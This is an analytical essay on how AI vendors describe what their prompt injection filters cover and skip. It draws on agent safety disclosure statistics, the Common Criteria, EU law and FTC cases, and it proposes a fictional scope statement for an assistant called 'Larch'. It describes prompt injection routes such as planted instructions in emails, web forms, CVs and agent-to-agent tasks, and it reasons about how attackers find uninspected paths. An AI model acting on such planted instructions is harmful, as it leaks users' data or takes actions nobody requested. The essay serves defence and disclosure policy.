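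In separate guidance for people who build agents, AWS says that guardrails reduce the likelihood of a successful injection and recommends also cleaning the input with ordinary code. GitHub warns customers that its firewall is not a complete security solution. General warnings like these are true of every protection in the table, so they can't help anyone choose between them or find the gap in a particular one.

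A smaller problem is that readers can't always tell when a vendor changed a page. OpenAI dated the Lockdown Mode announcement and the June update separately, but the help page, which has most of the detail, shows only how many days have passed since the last change. Someone who compares a copy saved in June with today's page can see that the text has changed but not when. ServiceNow dates its pages, but two copies with the same date can differ.

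Vendors mostly state a protection's limits away from the screen where users turn it on. The best counterexample is Codex's network access, where OpenAI puts the warning on the settings screen. The confirmation window that ChatGPT opens before turning on Lockdown Mode would be an obvious place for a similar warning. One sentence there about uploaded files would reach everyone who uses the setting, including those who never open the help page. OpenAI's instructions mention the window but don't describe its contents.

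### How much agent developers disclose

These five are large companies with big documentation teams, so their documentation is probably better than average. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader group of 30 widely used agents. The researchers searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each agent, from release date to emergency stop controls, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025.

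Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, which made 240 entries across the products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. Information was missing most often for business agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight items.

Some of the individual counts are worse:

- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
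- For 23, the researchers found no information about testing by a third party.
- Only seven came with a description of defences against prompt injection.
- Only four had a system card for the agent itself and not just for the model inside it.

A test of the bare model doesn't cover the paths that an agent's tools and memory create. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them, each of which has its own system card.

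Half of the agents were covered by a published safety framework, such as a company's policy on responsible AI, but at most a sixth had published internal safety results. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that these frameworks "sound reassuring" but that developers publish little of the evidence people need to understand the risks. A customer could easily take a general framework as proof that a particular product is safe, just as they could with a safety setting that is switched on.

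The Index records what outsiders could find, so a blank entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. A business software company, for example, may share results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test any of the products. The Index also predates both Lockdown Mode and auto mode. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the most open developers, so their newer documents aren't evidence that the others have become as open.

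The AI Agent Index's entry for ServiceNow shows how uncertain its individual judgements can be. It describes the guardrails running in the background as "unclear" and lists no safety evaluations. Yet ServiceNow had published an overview of Guardian, including its prompt injection filter, by July 2025. The researchers may have missed that page, or read it and still not known what the filter did for agents. Either is understandable, because ServiceNow spread the exceptions over several pages, and an administrator who spent an afternoon reading them would probably do no better.

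## What a scope statement should contain and what the law requires

A scope statement is a vendor's account of what a protection covers, what it leaves out and what it assumes. Software buyers have had something similar for more than 25 years under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

### How the Common Criteria describe a product

The developer writes a document called a security target, and a laboratory checks the product against it. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), an introduction by a testing laboratory, calls the security target the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on the product's exact security properties and the exact scope of the evaluation. A door lock can illustrate its main parts:

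- The target of evaluation is the exact product and configuration, such as one model of lock fitted to a wooden door.
- The threats are what the product should withstand, such as a passer-by trying the handle.
- The assumptions are conditions that other people have to maintain, such as nobody leaving a key under the mat.
- The security objectives are what the product and its surroundings must achieve, such as keeping the door shut to anyone without a key.

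The Common Criteria also have a place for an organisation's own policies, such as a rule that the last person out locks up.

A laboratory could test this lock thoroughly and certify it accurately. The certificate would still be of little use to a shopkeeper worried about burglars with crowbars, because the tests didn't cover crowbars.

Each evaluation also produces an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, which indicates how confident a buyer can be that the product meets its stated requirements, whatever those are. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, gives the example of software that very reliably paints the screen red, which could earn its developer a good rating even though the customer needs the screen painted black.

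### The users that Windows 2000 assumed

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002) reported that the certification took three years and cost millions of dollars, and that 15 countries accepted the standard.

Microsoft had Windows evaluated against a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. The profile, as quoted by Shapiro, assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers accidental or casual attempts to break security. It isn't meant for determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. Shapiro took this to mean that customers shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, use email on it or install software from anyone they didn't completely trust.

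Many customers bought Windows 2000 to do exactly those things. A buyer who took the certificate as proof that Windows could resist hackers would have had false assurance, although the certificate was accurate and the profile stated the limit plainly.

Shapiro had a competing interest because he was working on EROS, a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7. Other specialists might also dispute his dismissal of EAL4 as little more than a paperwork check. But his point about the assumptions comes from the profile itself, so it is easy to verify. He also concedes that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial systems like Linux did no better on the requirements.

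The profile's wording may have added to the confusion, because it describes an environment with a "moderate" level of risk. Anyone who saw that word and skipped the assumptions would have expected more protection than the profile offered. When a reader pointed out the word, Shapiro (2002) called it unfortunate in a follow-up, *Windows 2000 declared secure*. He blamed "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists, who worried that people would see high assurance as impossibly difficult.

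Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstate what can be inferred about a product's security from its EAL. Jarvis also pointed out that protection profiles are optional. A developer who writes a security target without one has more freedom to choose favourable threats and assumptions. A vendor that writes its own scope statement for an AI filter has the same freedom.

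The certificate also covered only specific versions of the software. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix. Anyone running a different service pack had a product that the laboratory had not evaluated. This rule is strict, but it makes clear which versions the result applies to. AI vendors change their products far more often, so under the same rule their statements would go out of date much sooner.

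### What the Cyber Resilience Act will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its Annex II lists information that manufacturers must give users, and several items resemble parts of a scope statement:

- the product's intended purpose, the security environment the manufacturer provides and the product's security properties
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks, including foreseeable misuse
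- the steps users must take to keep the product secure throughout its life
- how changes to the product can affect the security of data

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

Under the Act, a software update can count as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, or if it increases the cybersecurity risk. The recitals, which explain the Act's intentions, note that new features typically give attackers more to target. They give the example of a new input element, for which the manufacturer must ensure adequate checks. Connecting a mailbox to an assistant seems to fit that description.

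After a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product, which the manufacturer has to assess again. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, adds that manufacturers need not repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. They must also review whether new threats call for different tests, so periodically replaying the same stored attacks for years would not be enough. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the Act.

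Many AI assistants may fall outside these rules. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves, and usually excludes software that the vendor runs remotely. The Act does cover remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that an installed product needs to work, such as the online service behind a phone app, an example given in the recitals.

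Suppose the lettings agency's manager uses the same assistant through a phone app and a web browser. The Act would probably cover the app and the servers behind it, but it might not cover the browser version, even though the same filter would check her tenants' emails in both. This is an inference from the general rules, and the Commission may yet clarify how the Act fits with the EU's separate law on AI.

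The Act also imposes fewer duties on products sold before December 2027. The reporting duties still apply, but the rest apply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies the product after that date. Orrick notes that even then the manufacturer does not have to bring the whole product into compliance.

The Act is stricter about firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions, which an outside body must assess. A product does not need this assessment just because it contains a firewall, so an assistant with a built-in injection filter probably would not need it either.

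### Which AI systems the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring test results. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk AI systems must supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. The European Commission's *Article 13*, current to 27 July 2026, requires them to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that they tested and that customers can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level, and any changes they had already planned when they first assessed the system.

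The underlying security duty is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A planted instruction fits that description reasonably well, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

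Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but gives no number. The requirement can therefore apply to very different products, but a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a 5% attack success rate is appropriate for a particular system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

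Articles 13 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. Examples include software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The recruiter's software that scored a CV containing a hidden instruction would therefore probably count as high-risk. An assistant that summarises a lettings agency's email would not become high-risk just because strangers can write to the agency.

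The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the start of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Commission may also limit some duties for those products where other EU law protects people equally well. In most cases, a system already on the market when the rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly.

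The Omnibus also covers information that businesses must give each other. If a company turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the terms could replace a detailed account of what the filter misses.

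### The American rule against deceptive claims

In the US, by contrast, Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and it already applies to software vendors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, can act against misleading claims about security, but the section doesn't prescribe a list of limits that vendors must publish.

In November 2020, the FTC announced a settlement with the videoconferencing company Zoom. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) describes five allegations, including three about encryption. According to the FTC, Zoom said it offered end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people in a meeting can decrypt it, but kept keys on its own servers that could have given it access. It advertised a 256-bit encryption key but used a 128-bit one. It also said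 that it stored recordings securely as soon as a meeting ended, but some stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

The other two allegations concerned an update in July 2018. Zoom installed a hidden program on 3.8 million Macs. The program bypassed a warning in Apple's Safari browser and stayed even if the user deleted Zoom. The FTC called this unfair. It also called Zoom's description of the update deceptive, because Zoom had mentioned minor bug fixes and had not adequately disclosed the program or its effect on Safari's protection.

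That last allegation is particularly relevant to AI settings because it suggests that a vendor can deceive people by leaving out an important effect of an update, even if the fixes it mentions are real. A vendor that added a path around an existing filter and announced only "improved connectivity" might face a similar complaint. However, Zoom's update disabled another company's safeguard, which is more blatant than adding a feature that an old filter doesn't inspect.

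The FTC said that Zoom's encryption claims had given users a "false sense of security". The FTC's order bans Zoom from misrepresenting its security features and requires outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The FTC finalized the order in January 2021 by a vote of 3 to 2.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement because it gave affected users no help and required no payment from Zoom. He noted that small businesses often have nobody in charge of information security, so they rely on what vendors tell them. The majority replied that seeking more would probably have meant long litigation over relief that a court was unlikely to grant. The settlement put new safeguards in place sooner, but it did not help firms that had already chosen Zoom because of its encryption claims.

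The FTC's case against Evolv concerned how well the company's AI-powered scanners, which screen people in schools and elsewhere, detect weapons. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons without mistaking personal items for them. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first count as covering "false and unsubstantiated" claims. The word "unsubstantiated" matters to AI vendors because they can get into trouble for claiming more than their evidence supports.

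The FTC (2024) asked a court on 26 November to enter an order that Evolv had agreed to. The order would ban unsupported claims about weapons detection and let certain schools cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years. The right to cancel would give those schools a practical remedy that Zoom's small business customers never got.

Both companies settled, so neither case shows how a judge would treat a safety setting's name. The case against Zoom was comparatively easy to make because "end-to-end encryption" has an accepted technical meaning and Zoom's system did not meet it. "Prompt injection protection" has no accepted meaning that specifies which paths a filter must inspect, so a vendor could argue that the name accurately describes a filter that reads only typed messages. A claim to cover "all" features is easier to disprove, since one exempt feature is enough. ServiceNow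 made such a claim about Guardian and listed exceptions on other pages. Whether those exceptions were enough to correct the claim would depend on how prominent they were and what customers understood.

### A one-page scope statement

The example statement below is for Larch, an office assistant for small businesses, and covers its setting called "Email and web page injection filter". Larch, the filter and all the test results are fictional.

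| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Larch Office 7, filter version 4.2. Statement dated 1 December 2026. |
| Threats | Outsiders who plant instructions in an email or web page to make Larch leak data or do something the user did not request. |
| Paths inspected | Text of incoming emails. Text of web pages that Larch opens. |
| Paths excluded | Messages that staff type or paste. Attachments and images. Entries in web forms. Larch's memory. Tasks from other agents. You can switch off any of these except typed messages under "Sources". |
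| Action on detection | Larch does not read the email or page, and tells the user why. The filter cannot undo earlier actions. If you choose "log only", Larch reads the text as usual. |
| Test and date | 2–20 November 2026. Outside testers made 2,000 attempts in 50 scenarios and adapted their attacks after failures. Larch leaked test data or took a forbidden action in 41 of 1,000 attempts by email and 23 of 1,000 by web page. These successes came from 9 scenarios. The filter also blocked 11 of 2,000 harmless items. |
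| Assumptions | You have chosen "block". Only staff can use staff accounts. Larch has only the tools we supply. Emails and pages are in English. |
| Out of date when | We add a source, a tool or a way to send data. We change the model or the filter. You connect your own tool. Otherwise, on 1 June 2027. |

Everyone who uses the switch will see from the setting's name that it concerns emails and web pages, but the exclusions matter most for preventing false assurance. An administrator who assumed that the filter checks web forms can find out in a few seconds that it doesn't, and see where to turn the forms off.

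In Larch's test results, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, and the testers broke 18% of the scenarios. A rival could test against a fixed set of old attacks, report a 0% success rate, and look much safer. Vendors will be reluctant to publish figures like Larch's unless their competitors have to run a comparable test.

Vendors could also make a statement look better by leaving out awkward paths. A protection profile for AI assistants could prevent this by requiring every vendor to mark each path on a standard list as inspected, excluded or absent from the product. A buyer could then compare two assistants line by line. Somebody would have to keep the list up to date. The Windows example also shows that people can misunderstand even a standard profile if they see only the certificate.

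Neither EU law clearly requires this much. Annex II of the Cyber Resilience Act could justify asking for the threats, the assumptions and the effect of changes, and Article 13 of the AI Act could justify asking for the test results of a high-risk system. But neither specifically requires a list of paths that a filter skips or an expiry date. A vendor might try to comply with a general warning that no filter is perfect, from which the lettings manager would learn nothing about her repair form.

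### Three objections to publishing the limits

The obvious worry is that a list of excluded paths tells attackers where to go. It does, but secrecy may not delay them much. Suppose a product has N open paths, its filter skips K of them, and an attacker tries the paths in random order without repeating any. The average number of paths they must try before reaching one that the filter skips is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

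The veterinary practice's assistant has seven open paths, and its filter skips four. Without a published list of the skipped paths, an attacker would need 1.6 tries on average to find one, so the list would save them only 0.6 tries. If the filter skipped only one path, they would need four tries on average, and the list would save them three. The objection to publishing the list therefore gets stronger as coverage improves. It's also stronger if each failed attempt alerts the administrator, because an attacker who has to experiment may get caught.

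But a vendor whose filter skips most paths protects very little by keeping the gaps secret. Researchers found the gaps in Copilot and ServiceNow's agents without a list from the vendors. Customers lose more from the secrecy, because they won't know to turn off or supervise a path that they think the filter covers.

Vendors should hold back some details, such as the wording that gets past a classifier or a flaw they haven't fixed. The Cyber Resilience Act allows manufacturers to delay publishing information about a fixed vulnerability until users can install the fix, if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. Delay makes sense when an update will remove the flaw, but not when a filter skips web forms by design, because no update is coming and customers have to protect themselves.

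A second problem is that few people will read the statement. Research on browsers found that naming a specific limit can help people who do read it, but readers of the public Windows profile still argued about what it meant. A statement might still help people who never open it, because one careful reader in a purchasing department can reject a product for thousands of employees, and a journalist or competitor can point out a gap. Small businesses benefit less, for the reason Chopra gave. The lettings agency has no purchasing department, and the manager may see only the switch.

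The third objection is that vendors could use a scope statement to shift blame. If an attack arrived through a repair form, Larch's maker could point to the exclusion and say the agency had accepted the risk. That would be fair if the manager had seen a clear warning and could easily turn the form off. It would be much less fair if the form was on by default, the agency needed it for daily work and the only alternative was to approve hundreds of requests by hand.

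The Cyber Resilience Act gives customers some protection against this. As Orrick explains the guidance, a manufacturer can't decide which risks to accept based on cost or its own risk tolerance. It must address them well enough to meet the Act's requirements, and if the available measures fall short, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A warning alone would not be enough. But many assistants that run entirely on a vendor's servers may fall outside the Act, so their customers would have to rely on contracts and other law.

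### Designs that depend less on reading

A vendor could show coverage on the settings page, beside each source the customer has connected. The lettings manager would see "inspected" next to tenants' emails and "not inspected" next to the repair form, with a switch for each. The software could generate this list from the live settings, so connecting a new mailbox would add a line immediately. A help page can't do that because it describes the product in general, not one customer's setup.

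The page could also show when the filter last received text from each source. If the manager saw that tenants had sent 40 emails that morning but the filter had last checked one three weeks ago, she would know that something was wrong. This would reveal the kind of fault Zhang and colleagues found, where a filter never receives the text it should judge. It wouldn't reveal when the filter misjudges text it does receive. Some people would also read "inspected" as "safe". A label such as "inspected, some attacks may get through" would be more accurate, though longer and easier to ignore.

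Keeping new features off until the filter covers them would protect people who never look at the settings. If every open path is covered (E ⊆ C), then no path gives false assurance (F is empty), whatever the customer believes. None of the other designs can guarantee this. This design also fits the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that products come with secure default settings.

A strict rule would make customers wait longer for features they want. If a good filter for tasks between agents takes two years to build, the rule would prevent agents from exchanging tasks for two years, even in offices where they handle only low-risk work such as lunch orders. Vendors could let an administrator open one path that the protection doesn't cover at a time, after a warning that names the path. But if every useful feature needs that step, administrators may approve the warnings as automatically as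 Claude Code users approve commands.

The rule also depends on an honest definition of "covered". A vendor under pressure to launch could attach a weak filter to a new path and call that path covered. F would be empty, but attacks would still succeed. The vendor should therefore test the filter on the new path before turning the feature on by default.

A vendor can often avoid retesting everything after each change, which would be slow, especially with attackers who adapt over hundreds of rounds. An assistant with seven ways in and three ways out has 21 combinations to test. Adding an eighth way in creates three more, which the vendor could test before launch, leaving the other 21 for the next full test. Adding a fourth way out instead would create seven. Replacing the underlying model could affect every combination, so the vendor would have to repeat the whole test or mark the old result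 as out of date.

A vendor with limited time should probably first test the filter on features that let an assistant act on strangers' text without approval, since a mistake there can send out data before anyone notices. Those features should stay off until then. Features that can only display a wrong answer could launch sooner, labeled "not inspected" on the settings page.
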